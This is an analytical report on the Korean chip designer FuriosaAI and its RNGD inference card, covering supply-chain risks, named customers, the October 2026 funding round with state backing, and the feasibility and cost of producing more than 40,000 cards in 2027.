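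FuriosaAI and ASUS have worked together since FuriosaAI commercialised its first chip. Ju said ASUS had kept a low profile then and would now commit more resources. The two companies plan to move on to servers, racks and whole data centres, which suggests ASUS's work on RNGD so far has mostly been on the card. It isn't clear from the interview who builds FuriosaAI's own server.

The two companies also spoke of AI infrastructure on a scale of hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts. Even 100 megawatts of RNGD servers would need about 267,000 cards, more than thirteen times the 2026 target. Neither company mentioned an order or a date, so this seems to be an ambition for later products.

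### What it would take to replace a supplier

Losing TSMC would be the most serious problem. To move RNGD to Samsung, engineers would have to redo the physical design with Samsung's building blocks, license new circuits for the connection to the memory, pay for another set of masks, design a new package, and then test samples and fix any faults. RNGD took twenty months to get from its first samples to the January delivery, not counting the earlier layout work. A Samsung version begun at the end of 2026 would therefore probably not arrive until late 2028 or after. FuriosaAI hopes to be selling its third-generation chip by then, so in practice RNGD will stay with TSMC for as long as the company makes it.

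Changing the memory supplier would be easier, since HBM follows an industry standard. Samsung also makes HBM3, while Micron skipped that generation for the faster HBM3E. FuriosaAI would still have to check that another maker's stacks worked reliably with its processor and survived the heat of the package, and then persuade that maker to sell it some. Renegade+, a planned version of the card with two HBM3E stacks and about 72 gigabytes of memory, would give the company more choice, because all three big memory makers sell HBM3E. KoreaTechDesk reported in February that the double-chip Renegade+ Max would enter mass production in the second half of 2026, but there has been little news since about whether it did.

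Many electronics manufacturers can assemble a card like RNGD's, so ASUS is probably the easiest of the current manufacturers to replace. A replacement would still need time to set up its production line, find parts and pass quality tests, which would disrupt deliveries for some months. GUC has already finished the design, so losing it would matter mainly if it still manages testing and orders. FuriosaAI has turned to the American company Broadcom for its third-generation chip.

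Three of the four suppliers are Taiwanese. A serious earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could halt processor production, packaging and card assembly at the same time. A second card assembler in Korea could then keep working only until it used up the processors in stock.

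## The customers named in 2026 and how much each is known to take

By early December 2026, three Korean companies, LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage, were reported to be using RNGD in live services. None appears to have disclosed how many cards it has. The only public figure is for a data centre under construction in Stockholm, where the partners plan to install more than 8,800 cards. FuriosaAI's other announcements concern trials, a memorandum and a sales office.

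The table puts the strongest commitments first.

| Commitment | Who | What it involves | Cards disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | LG | Runs its EXAONE language models on RNGD | None |
| Live service | Samsung SDS | Rents out RNGD cards through its cloud | None |
| Live service | Upstage | Generates search overviews for the Daum web portal | None |
| Planned supply | I/ONX and Velox | Data centre in Stockholm | 1,800, then more than 7,000 |
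| Adoption "in progress" | Korean public bodies, financial firms and power plants | Not described | None |
| Trial | European companies | Test servers in Lisbon | None |
| Memorandum | AMD and MangoBoost | Demonstration cluster in Seoul | None |
| Sales presence | FuriosaAI's Singapore subsidiary | Sales and technical support | None |

None of these is clearly a signed contract for a stated number of cards. Stockholm comes closest.

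### LG

LG chose RNGD in July 2025, after the performance test described earlier. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Gets a Rival* reported that LG would put the chip in its EXAONE servers for use in electronics, finance and logistics. LG also intended to use it for ChatEXAONE, an in-house AI agent it planned to offer to other companies.

It is less clear how much of this LG has done. In early September 2026 Paik told 권 that adoption for EXAONE was "in progress". The following week Kwon reported that LG AI Research was already using RNGD in commercial services, and according to the October press release on Design & Reuse, LG Group was running its EXAONE deployments on the chip. All three accounts could be true if LG has some services running and is adding more. LG confirmed in 2025 that it had chosen RNGD, but the later accounts seem to come from FuriosaAI.

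Even a large EXAONE service might not need many cards. In the 2025 test, four cards ran the 32-billion-weight model, so 100 copies would need 400 cards, or 2% of the 2026 target. LG would need far more if it sold ChatEXAONE widely to other companies.

### Samsung SDS

In July 2026 Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, launched a cloud service that rents out RNGD cards. It is called "NPU-as-a-service" because NPU, for neural processing unit, is the usual name for such chips in Korea. ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026), which draws on the trade site Data Center Dynamics, says the cards are in Samsung SDS's data centre in Dongtan, south of Seoul. Customers can rent one, two, four or eight cards at a time.

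The launch is good evidence that Samsung SDS considers RNGD reliable enough to offer to its own customers, but it is little evidence of how many cards those customers want. Samsung SDS could offer all four sizes with a single eight-card server, though it presumably has more than one.

A cloud provider also has to install cards before anyone can rent them. Suppose it buys 50 servers, which hold 400 cards, and its customers rent 100 of the cards on an average day. FuriosaAI has sold 400 cards, but the provider has no reason to order more until rentals grow. A second, larger order would be much better evidence of demand than the launch. The two companies don't seem to have published their terms, so FuriosaAI may also have lent the first servers or agreed to share the rental income.

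Cloud rentals could also lead outsiders to count the same cards twice. If a bank announces that it uses RNGD through Samsung SDS, the cards it uses are already among those Samsung SDS has installed.

### Upstage

Upstage is a Korean AI company that develops the Solar family of language models. It uses RNGD to generate the AI overviews that appear with search results on Daum, a Korean web portal run by AXZ. The main account is FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum*, published in July 2026, which reports that engineers from Upstage and FuriosaAI got the model running on RNGD "in days".

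A service with millions of users may need relatively few cards. Suppose, for example, that Daum shows 3 million overviews a day, each 300 tokens long. That is 900 million tokens a day, or about 10,400 a second on average. If peak demand is three times the average, the service must generate about 31,000 tokens a second. One card generated 3,265 a second in FuriosaAI's test with an 8-billion-weight model, so ten cards would be enough. A larger model, long prompts full of search results and spare capacity for breakdowns could raise that to a hundred or more, which would still be a very small part of 20,000.

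The three companies are also considering moving Daum's embedding models from conventional processors to RNGD. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. Another option is to run several specialised versions of a model on one shared set of weights. Daum could then add features without loading a separate model for each, so the number of cards could grow more slowly than the number of features.

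Upstage also has a partnership with AMD, so RNGD has to compete for Upstage's future workloads. AMD's announcement of the partnership quotes Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, calling AMD "a cornerstone of global AI computing infrastructure".

### The Stockholm data centre

The Stockholm project involves three companies. Velox is developing the building and will operate it, I/ONX HPC, an American AI infrastructure company, will put the computing systems together, and FuriosaAI will supply cards and software. In its announcement of 4 August, FuriosaAI (2026) gave this schedule:

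| Stage | Power | Expected date | RNGD cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 2 MW | Early 2027 | 1,800 |
| Second addition | 8 MW | Later in 2027 | Part of the "more than 7,000" |
| Remainder | 5 MW | Not given | Part of the "more than 7,000" |

Press coverage made the deal sound firmer than this announcement did. According to a Korean report the next day, FuriosaAI said it "will supply" more than 8,800 cards. The company's own post says that I/ONX "plans to deploy" them under a "project framework", and that technical validation and supply planning would continue over the coming months. A binding order would normally have fixed the quantity and delivery dates already, so the 8,800 is probably a plan the partners can still change.

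The announcement doesn't identify the buyer either. I/ONX is the most likely buyer because it plans to deploy the cards. But Velox will rent out the finished capacity, so Velox or an outside investor could own the hardware. The announcement doesn't mention a price, a deposit, a lender or any company that has agreed to rent the capacity. Without tenants or committed financing, the later phases could easily shrink or be delayed.

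Data Center Map's directory entry *Velox DCI Stockholm* adds some reasons for caution. It describes the site as the first data centre of Velox, of Frisco, Texas, and says the exact address isn't public. It dates the start of construction to the first quarter of 2026, whereas FuriosaAI wrote in August that Velox had "recently" broken ground. If work started only in the summer, Velox has well under a year to get the first phase running on time. The entry also lists "over 7,000" RNGD cards, perhaps because it leaves out the first 1,800.

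RNGD cards will use less than half of the site's power. Each card accounts for 375 watts in FuriosaAI's own server, as calculated earlier. At that rate, 1,800 cards draw about 0.7 megawatts, a third of the first phase's power, and all 8,800 would draw 3.3 megawatts, or 22% of the full 15. GPUs at the site will handle training and other work, while RNGD handles inference. If tenants preferred GPUs, the operators could install them in place of RNGD cards without redesigning the project, and FuriosaAI would lose sales even if the data centre opened as planned.

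Given how long production takes, the first 1,800 cards probably have to come from 2026 output. Most of the later cards would come from 2027 output, and some could come after that. If the partners spread 7,000 cards evenly over the remaining 13 megawatts, about 4,300 would go into the 8 megawatts planned for 2027 and 2,700 into the last 5 megawatts, which have no date.

### Public-sector use in Korea

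In the September interview, Paik also said that adoption was under way in the public sector, in finance and at power plants. He didn't name any organisations or give quantities, so adoption could mean anything from a purchase to a trial with one server.

The Korean government wants more use of domestic chips. *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축(종합)* (서, 2026) reports that at an industry meeting on 20 August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised more support for trials of Korean NPUs in working data centres. He wanted successful examples as soon as possible, which suggests that there weren't many yet.

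Support for trials could help FuriosaAI win customers, but it isn't a purchase. FuriosaAI would also have to share any money, since other Korean chip designers, including Rebellions, HyperAccel, DeepX and Mobilint, attended the same meeting.

### Lisbon, Singapore and the agreement with AMD

On 7 July 2026 FuriosaAI (2026) announced that it was installing RNGD servers at a Lisbon data centre owned by Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space. The Next Web's *South Korea’s FuriosaAI brings its Nvidia-challenger chips to Europe* described the cards as already "switched on". The installation is meant to let European companies try the cards. Equinix is providing the space, and nothing suggests that it has bought any cards.

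The trials had begun by mid-September. 권 (2026), in *[AI프리즘] 에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*, a Yonhap news agency report, quoted FuriosaAI product manager Yoon Ji-hoon as saying the company had needed data-centre space for customer trials. FuriosaAI hopes to attract AI startups, banks, insurers and governments. It chose Europe partly because strict data rules there make companies more interested in running AI on equipment they control. If the trials succeed, it plans to run some services on its own servers, then either introduce its cards to cloud companies or expand the services itself.

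That last option would complicate any count of sales, because the cards FuriosaAI used to run its own paid service would be deployed and generating revenue without having been sold. The company would also have to pay for them up front and recover the cost over several years.

The Singapore subsidiary is at an earlier stage. Kwon says that Addison Chi, the vice president for Asia-Pacific sales, runs it and that its staff will help customers from their first tests to commercial use. FuriosaAI didn't announce an order when it announced the subsidiary.

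The only new deal that seems to have become public in November or early December is a memorandum of understanding with AMD and MangoBoost, a Korean company that designs chips for moving data around a data centre. 권 (2026) reported the agreement on 4 November in *AMD, 망고부스트·퓨리오사AI와 이기종 AI 인프라 추진*. The partners plan to build a first reference cluster in Seoul in spring 2027 as a working example to show other buyers. AMD will provide conventional processors and GPUs, and FuriosaAI its accelerators. 권 (2026) wrote in *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축* that the partners were considering MangoBoost's existing facilities for the site and would test how well the different chips work together.

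A test cluster doesn't need many cards, and neither report gives a number. The agreement could matter more later if AMD recommends the combination to its customers. But AMD also sells GPUs for inference, so it has a reason to keep RNGD's share of each system small.

FuriosaAI has described RNGD's role in two ways. In the September interview, Paik called it a substitute for GPUs, not a complement. In August, the company's chief technology officer, Kim Han-jun, told the meeting with the minister that data centres need a mix of accelerators from several suppliers. The Stockholm and AMD projects both fit Kim's description. Buyers may find it easier to add some RNGD cards to a GPU system than to replace the GPUs, but each project then needs fewer RNGD cards.

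### How much of the output has a named buyer

FuriosaAI's targets for 2026 and 2027 total a little over 60,000 cards. Stockholm's 8,800 cards equal about 15% of that total. They also equal 44% of the 2026 target, but that comparison is misleading because most of them aren't due until well into 2027 or later.

| | Cards | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, first phase | 1,800 | 3% |
| Stockholm by the end of 2027, if the later cards are spread evenly by power | About 6,100 | 10% |
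| Stockholm, whole plan | 8,800 | 15% |
| Planned output with no card number attached to any named customer | 51,200 | 85% |

The gap is wider for 2026 alone. If the first Stockholm phase takes 1,800 cards from this year's output, the other 18,200 have no publicly stated destination. LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage must have some of them, but it isn't possible to say whether they have a few hundred or most of the total.

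This doesn't show that the cards are unsold. Companies often keep the size of their hardware orders private, because it could help competitors estimate their capacity and help other suppliers in negotiations. FuriosaAI may also have customers that don't want to be named. And 18,200 cards isn't an enormous amount of computing. They would fill 2,275 of FuriosaAI's servers and draw about 6.8 megawatts, less than half of what Velox plans for one site in Stockholm. A few large Korean companies could take that many if they moved a substantial share of their AI services to RNGD.

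Without those figures, we also can't rule out that a large part of the output is in a warehouse. FuriosaAI wrote in July that 20,000 chips were "on track for delivery this year", which could mean delivery to customers or to FuriosaAI itself. Dina quoted Paik in October as seeing "strong demand", but Paik gave no order total. The company's accounts for 2026 should be more informative, because they would normally show revenue and the value of unsold stock.

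All three live deployments are in Korea, and Korean customers may have reasons to choose RNGD that foreign ones don't. The government is encouraging the use of domestic chips, and LG planned to sell RNGD servers jointly with FuriosaAI. FuriosaAI also depends heavily on a few customers. If LG or Samsung SDS ordered no more, the company would lose one of the two large customers that it and its investors cite most often.

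Until the Stockholm site opens, FuriosaAI's publicly known business outside Korea consists mainly of trials. Stockholm would change that considerably, since even its first phase might be larger than some of the Korean deployments.

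## The October 2026 funding round and what the money is for

FuriosaAI has to pay for most of its cards before customers pay for them, and until recently it had little money to do so. It raised $246 million in total between its founding in 2017 and July 2025. Its Series D round in October 2026 raised two and a half times that amount.

### From the Meta offer to the Series D

About half of the $246 million came from a July 2025 bridge round, a smaller round meant to fund a company until its next large one. It raised $125 million and valued FuriosaAI at $735 million. FuriosaAI said at the time that it would use the money to speed up RNGD's mass production and prepare for its next chip. More than 40 institutions took part, according to the startup news site Wowtale (2025). The state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) invested KRW 30 billion of the KRW 170 billion total. The Industrial Bank of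 Korea, also state-controlled, and two of its affiliates added KRW 21 billion, so state-controlled banks supplied at least 30% of the round.

A few months earlier, FuriosaAI had reportedly turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta. Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) dates the offer to March 2025 and puts it at about KRW 1.2 trillion. The bridge investors valued the company at much less, KRW 830 billion before their investment. Part of the gap is normal, because buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. The refusal seems to have helped FuriosaAI with state lenders. In another Wowtale report (2025), an Industrial Bank of Korea official praised the company as "a symbol of domestic technological self-reliance" for refusing American offers.

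In January 2026, the month the first 4,000 units arrived, Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI was seeking to raise $300 million to $500 million. The company had hired Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities to help, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the report, *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026). The round was possibly its last before a share listing in 2027.

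By the end of May the plan had grown to about KRW 800 billion, with the state supplying half. In late July, 박 (2026) wrote in *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* that investors would finish paying in early August, but FuriosaAI didn't announce the round's completion until 29 October. The final sum was KRW 820 billion, or $620 million. 전 (2026) reported in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조* that this was far above the original target. It was far above the January range, but only about KRW 20 billion more than the May plan.

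### Who put in the money

FuriosaAI's press release on Design & Reuse gives sums for four investors or groups of investors. The last row is what remains.

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund (South Korean state) | $280 million | 45% |
| Existing shareholders, including $22 million from KDB | $125 million | 20% |
| International investors | $110 million | 18% |
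| UAMCO, a Korean asset manager | $30 million | 5% |
| No published breakdown | About $75 million | 12% |

Peddie put the unallocated part at $105 million, which includes UAMCO's $30 million. Some of the other $75 million must have come from the Export-Import Bank of Korea and Hanwha Asset Management, which both joined the round but whose contributions aren't public. The company called UAMCO its largest new domestic investor after the state fund, so each of them put in less than $30 million, and at least $15 million came from someone else. Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group were on the list of expected investors in May and may have supplied part of that.

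The state's share of the round is larger than the 45% in the first row, because KDB's $22 million raises it to 49%. The Export-Import Bank, which was making its first direct investment in a startup, is also state-owned. If it put in more than about $8 million, the state supplied over half of the round.

Infinitum, an American firm, was the largest international investor. 전 notes that the firm had earlier led a large investment in Groq, an American designer of inference chips, so it presumably knows this market. The other international investors were Cisco Investments, Jericho Capital, Worldline Capital, NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi and QUDA Capital Partners of Singapore. QUDA's founder, Charlie Foo, is a former Nvidia executive and FuriosaAI's principal adviser, so QUDA's investment is weaker evidence of what outsiders think of the company.

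FuriosaAI's three seed investors (NAVER, DSC Investment and KDB Capital) all invested again. Yong Jung Park of NAVER Ventures said the company was at the point of moving "from proving its technology to proving its business".

### What the valuation means

The $2.9 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the $620 million. If all the money bought new shares, investors in the round received about 21% of the company, and the National Growth Fund alone received just under 10%. A shareholder who owned 10% beforehand and bought no shares in the round would now own about 7.9%.

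Dina and others reported that the valuation had quadrupled since 2025. The share price rose less, because part of the increase is the new cash. Without that cash, the company was worth about KRW 3 trillion in October 2026, up from KRW 1 trillion just after the bridge round. The share price therefore roughly tripled, assuming the company issued few other shares in between.

On the same assumption, the shareholders who turned Meta down hold shares worth about twice its offer, but only on paper. A post-money valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share in the company, and nobody has tested whether older shareholders could sell at that price.

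### The National Growth Fund

South Korea launched the National Growth Fund in December 2025 to finance high-tech industries it considers strategic, according to *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025), published by the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator. The fund is meant to supply KRW 150 trillion over five years, half from a public fund that KDB manages and half from financial companies, other private investors and individuals. FuriosaAI's KRW 370 billion is large for the company but only about 0.5% of the public half.

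The government also put in KRW 1 trillion from its 2026 budget on terms that make it absorb losses before private investors do, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). If a pool held 10 units of this money and 90 from private investors, and its investments lost 8 units, the government would bear the whole loss. It is unclear whether any of FuriosaAI's private investors have this protection.

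FuriosaAI was the third company to get a direct investment from the fund, after Rebellions and Upstage. 유 (2026) notes in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* that all three make models or chips for other companies to build on, not chatbots or other services. People in the industry took this as a sign that the fund puts infrastructure first.

FuriosaAI's round was planned at KRW 800 billion. According to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*, the fund's committee approved KRW 370 billion on 28 May, KDB was to add 30 billion, and private investors would supply the other 400 billion. Headlines about the fund tend to overstate its contribution, and several described the full KRW 800 billion as an investment in FuriosaAI. Rebellions had a similar arrangement in March, when the fund supplied KRW 250 billion and KDB 50 billion of a KRW 640 billion round, as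 Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026) reported.

The committee said the money was for expanding RNGD production and developing Gen 3. No conditions on the FuriosaAI investment appear to be public. Accounts of the committee's decision mention no production target, deadline, board seat or requirement to manufacture in Korea. An investor putting in $280 million would normally get some contractual rights, so there are probably terms that neither side has disclosed. Private investors were expected to match the state's money, which is the closest thing to a known condition.

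### For and against state backing

The government argues that FuriosaAI needs money to cover the delay between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. An official at the Financial Services Commission said the investment would help the company through full-scale mass production without "any capital gaps", according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*. The official also expected FuriosaAI's design skills to give it an edge in the world market.

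Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* reported that Lee Eog-weon, the commission's chairman, visited the company in May and said he wanted finance to supply "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return, for the sake of AI sovereignty. On this view, Korea benefits from having its own supplier of AI chips even if a private investor would find the returns too slow or too uncertain.

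Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, thinks state support can get FuriosaAI past its financing difficulties. But she also told Financial News that the company's revenue was still modest and that it was losing money. One reason the fund's committee gave for investing was that FuriosaAI hadn't yet reached large-scale sales and needed public money in the meantime.

Who is right depends on why sales have been low. The state is covering a temporary gap if customers were waiting for cards that didn't exist until 2026, but it is paying for cards that may go unsold if few customers want them. The live services at LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage favour the first explanation, but without order sizes they aren't conclusive.

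The sovereignty argument is weaker for RNGD because the chip depends on Taiwanese suppliers. Korean public money can keep the design, the software and the company's ownership in Korea, but it doesn't protect Korea's supply of RNGD cards from a crisis in Taiwan.

State money also makes the valuation harder to interpret. A government pursuing an industrial policy may accept a price that an ordinary investor would refuse, and private investors may join partly because they expect the government to keep supporting the company. The $110 million from foreign investors is better evidence of the company's value, since they have no duty to help Korean industry, but it bought them less than 4% of the company.

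Asia Business Daily's list of the fund's AI investments up to April also includes Rebellions, a FuriosaAI competitor; Upstage, a FuriosaAI customer; and KRW 400 billion in cheap loans to Naver, a FuriosaAI shareholder. Backing two rival chip designers is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which will succeed. But if state-backed companies buy chips from other state-backed companies, their orders are weaker evidence that RNGD can win customers on its own merits.

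### Three declared uses and no published split

FuriosaAI plans to spend the money on making more RNGD cards, strengthening its software and speeding up Gen 3. It doesn't seem to have published how much will go to each.

Korean reports differ in emphasis. In October, 전 wrote that the company would concentrate the new money on RNGD's supply chain and software while pressing ahead with Gen 3. In July, 이 had reported in ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, that FuriosaAI was drawing up a research and development plan worth a trillion won or more, including the state fund's money, and that a considerable part would go to Gen 3.

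These accounts are compatible because they describe different budgets. The July plan covered several years of research and development, so it would naturally favour a new chip over manufacturing an existing one. It was also larger than the Series D. If the plan is for exactly KRW 1 trillion, spending the entire round on it would still leave KRW 180 billion to come from sales, loans or later investors, and RNGD production would need additional money.

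The uses also tie up money for different lengths of time. If FuriosaAI spends $100 million on cards early in 2027 and customers have paid for them by the autumn, it can spend the same $100 million on the next batch. Money spent on Gen 3 won't start coming back until that chip goes on sale, in 2028 at the earliest. Financial News put the planned work with Broadcom alone at more than KRW 200 billion, about a quarter of the round. Slow RNGD sales would therefore leave cash tied up in unsold cards just as spending on the new chip rises.

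Software is probably the cheapest of the three, because most of the cost is salaries. Paying 200 engineers a hypothetical $150,000 each per year would cost $30 million a year, about 5% of the round.

The round closed too late to fund the start of production for more than a few of the 2026 cards. Unless some investors paid early, FuriosaAI had to start producing the rest with what remained of its earlier funding and any loans, customer payments or supplier credit. It can use the Series D to pay outstanding bills for 2026, but the money should mainly affect production in 2027.

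### Revenue, losses and the delayed listing

FuriosaAI's revenue in 2025 was KRW 5.7 billion, according to 박, or about $4.3 million at the exchange rate used for the round. The Series D is therefore about 144 times its revenue for that year. 박 compared three Korean AI chip companies in July, before FuriosaAI's valuation reached KRW 3.8 trillion:

| Company | 2025 revenue | Valuation in July 2026 | Valuation divided by revenue |
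|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | KRW 5.7 billion | KRW 3.4 trillion | About 600 |
| Rebellions | KRW 32 billion | About KRW 3 trillion | About 94 |
| DeepX | KRW 3.3 billion | About KRW 2.85 trillion | About 860 |

FuriosaAI's October valuation was about 670 times its 2025 revenue. That ratio is extremely high, but 2025 is a poor year to judge it by because RNGD's first large batch arrived only in January 2026. Investors were paying for sales they expected later. For the valuation to be ten times annual revenue, FuriosaAI would need $290 million in annual sales. At a hypothetical $10,000 per card, that means selling 29,000 cards a year, or almost three-quarters of its 2027 production target.

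Neither 박 nor Tae says how large the losses are, and the company's announcement of the round includes no figure for losses or spending. Both figures would be in the audited accounts. Past fundraising gives a rough idea of the scale. If FuriosaAI had spent the whole $246 million by July 2025, its spending would have averaged less than $3 million a month since 2017, not counting revenue, grants and loans.

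FuriosaAI can now spend much faster. It aims to list its shares in the second half of 2028, according to 박. If it raises no more money before then, the Series D would cover a monthly shortfall of $24 million to $31 million, depending on when it lists. Any cash left from earlier rounds would add to this.

The listing has slipped by at least half a year from the 2027 date reported in January. 박 explained that public investors might not accept the private valuation of a company with so little revenue. A person in the finance industry told 박 that FuriosaAI and its rivals would probably get a better price once they had higher sales or were breaking even. FuriosaAI does not appear to have announced a new date since the round closed.

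Rebellions plans to list on Korea's main stock exchange in the first half of 2027, before FuriosaAI does. Its share price would give FuriosaAI's investors their first public measure of how the market values a Korean designer of inference chips. If the listing goes badly, FuriosaAI could find it harder to raise money again before its own listing, in the same year that it has to pay for twice as many cards.

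## The plan for more than 40,000 units in 2027, and what could limit it

The 2027 target first became public on 13 July 2026, when 이 reported, citing industry sources, that FuriosaAI would raise RNGD output to between 40,000 and 50,000 units. According to the report, the company had brought the expansion forward because of growing demand from real customers. Mujtaba (2026) covered the story in English the same day in *Korean AI Startup, Furiosa AI, Is Doubling Its Chip Production*, with only the higher number in the headline. The article also described the chip now in production as a 2-nanometre chip, but that is the node planned for Gen 3.

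In October the company gave its own number, "over 40,000 units", in a press release that Design & Reuse ran. FuriosaAI has publicly committed only to this figure, the bottom of the July range, but it may not have cut its plan, since 50,000 is also over 40,000. Even the top of the July range would bring the two-year total to 70,000, well short of the "100K+" in the company's IFA Berlin listing.

To make 40,000 cards in a year, FuriosaAI must average about 3,300 a month. KoreaTechDesk reported in February that the company planned to reach 2,000 to 3,000 a month by the end of 2026. At those rates, it would make 24,000 to 36,000 cards in 2027, so output has to keep rising during the year. If output starts at 2,000 a month in January and rises evenly, it must reach about 4,700 a month by December.

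### What "secured" could mean

Rojas states the supply claim most fully, writing that FuriosaAI "has secured the memory and fab capacity to more than double that in 2027", where "that" is the 20,000 cards of 2026. Rojas doesn't attribute the claim, but Dina and Peddie both attribute it to FuriosaAI, though Peddie refers to "supply chain" instead of memory. The press release is more cautious about 2027, mentioning only "plans to more than double production".

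Chip companies use "secured" for several kinds of arrangement. Terms vary from contract to contract, but these are typical:

| Arrangement | What it binds the buyer to | What it binds the supplier to |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Little or nothing beyond the next few months | Nothing firm, though the supplier plans around it |
| Purchase order | Paying for the quantity, with cancellation charges that rise as work proceeds | Delivering the quantity, usually with limited liability for delays |
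| Reservation with a deposit | Taking an agreed volume, or else losing the deposit or paying for the shortfall | Holding capacity, and returning the deposit or making up the volume later if it fails |

FuriosaAI hasn't said which of these it has. Rojas writes that some of the new money is "already locked into future supply", which would mean deposits or orders. But Rojas gives no amount and may have inferred this from the word "secured".

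A firm reservation would make the target more believable but also riskier for the company. If customers wanted only 25,000 cards in 2027, FuriosaAI would still owe its suppliers for the rest of what it had reserved. A reservation may also leave the price open. Memory makers often agree on a volume for the year but renegotiate the price every quarter, so FuriosaAI could receive every stack it reserved and still pay far more than it budgeted.

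### Wafers, memory and power for 40,000 cards

A standard approximation gives the number of whole chips that fit on a wafer:

gross dies = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip, or die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the curved edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and the larger of the two published areas for RNGD, 653.4 square millimetres, the result is 108 − 26 = 82 chips. The smaller area gives 85.

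| Assumed yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 40,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | About 980 |
| 75% | 61.5 | About 650 |
| 90% | 73.8 | About 540 |

The lowest yield, 50%, is a reasonable pessimistic case. If defects occur at random and there are 0.1 of them per square centimetre (an assumed rate for a mature process), e^(−0.1 × 6.534), or 52%, of chips will have no defects. RNGD's spare slices should make some of the defective chips usable. Even at a 50% yield, the year's production needs only about 80 wafers a month, so wafer capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

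Memory is a larger purchase. Building 40,000 cards takes 80,000 HBM3 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, or 1.92 million gigabytes in total. Each card needs two stacks, so with 60,000 stacks FuriosaAI could build only 30,000 cards, however many processors TSMC delivered.

FuriosaAI lists each card at 180 watts, so 40,000 cards alone would draw 7.2 megawatts, about half of the 15 megawatts that complete servers would need. At five servers to a 15-kilowatt rack, customers would need room for 1,000 racks. That demand is modest when spread over many buildings, and it affects customers' electricity supply, not production.

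### What the batch might cost and bring in

FuriosaAI doesn't publish the card's price, nor do its suppliers publish theirs, so the costs below are assumptions chosen to cover a plausible range.

| Cost per card | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | $220 | $290 | $490 |
| Memory | $580 | $960 | $1,920 |
| Packaging and testing | $300 | $500 | $700 |
| Card parts and assembly | $400 | $600 | $900 |
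| Total | $1,500 | $2,350 | $4,010 |
| 40,000 cards | $60 million | $94 million | $160 million |
| Share of the $620 million round | 10% | 15% | 26% |

The processor row uses wafer prices of $16,000, $18,000 and $20,000, with yields of 90%, 75% and 50%. The memory row uses prices of $12, $20 and $40 per gigabyte. The table leaves out any margin for a design-service firm, the other parts of a server, and FuriosaAI's salaries, sales and support.

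On these assumptions, the price of memory matters much more than yield. Doubling the memory price adds $38 million to the middle case, while a drop in yield from 75% to 50% adds about $6 million.

Revenue is even harder to estimate. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which FuriosaAI compares with RNGD, sold for roughly $8,000 to $9,000 in 2025, and FuriosaAI, as a newcomer, might have to charge less. At an assumed $5,000 per card, 40,000 cards would bring in $200 million, about 47 times the company's 2025 revenue. At $10,000 per card, they would bring in $400 million.

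In the middle case, FuriosaAI would recover its manufacturing costs after selling 9,400 cards at $10,000 each or 18,800 at $5,000. In the high-cost case, at $5,000 each, it would have to sell about 32,000 cards, or 80% of the batch, to cover manufacturing alone. KoreaTechDesk warned in February that FuriosaAI might have to cut prices to win its most important customers and would then take longer to become profitable.

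The round can therefore pay for the 2027 batch in all three cases, even if the work with Broadcom takes another quarter of the funding. A lack of money probably won't stop FuriosaAI from making 40,000 cards.

### The memory shortage

Micron expects the shortage to tighten into 2028, according to Dina. The whole of FuriosaAI's 2027 plan would then fall within it.

New memory factories won't open in time to help. Samsung moved the groundbreaking for the last production line at its Pyeongtaek site from early 2027 to July 2026, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report relayed in Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. A memory plant usually takes about two years to go from groundbreaking to large-scale output, so this line would add little before mid-2028.

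The memory makers have little need for small customers. Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of KRW 107.4 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, including KRW 106.5 trillion from chips, according to a headline that ZDNet Korea ran beside 전's report on the Series D. At that rate, Samsung's chip business makes as much operating profit in about 17 hours as FuriosaAI raised in the round.

The largest buyers also reserve supply on a scale that FuriosaAI can't approach. The IEEE Communications Society reported that OpenAI had made agreements with SK hynix and Samsung worth an estimated $71.3 billion over four years. Under the agreements, the two memory makers were aiming for 900,000 memory wafers a month, more than double the world's HBM capacity at the time. Assuming one wafer yields 800 gigabytes of working HBM, FuriosaAI needs 2,400 wafers for all of 2027, or about two hours of production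 at that target rate.

Lee (2026), in *Nvidia's CEO says new Vera chip will use SK Hynix's memory chips*, reported in June that SK hynix and Nvidia were also preparing to do more business together over the coming year. Vera is a conventional processor that doesn't use HBM, but its memory competes with HBM for SK hynix's factory space and investment.

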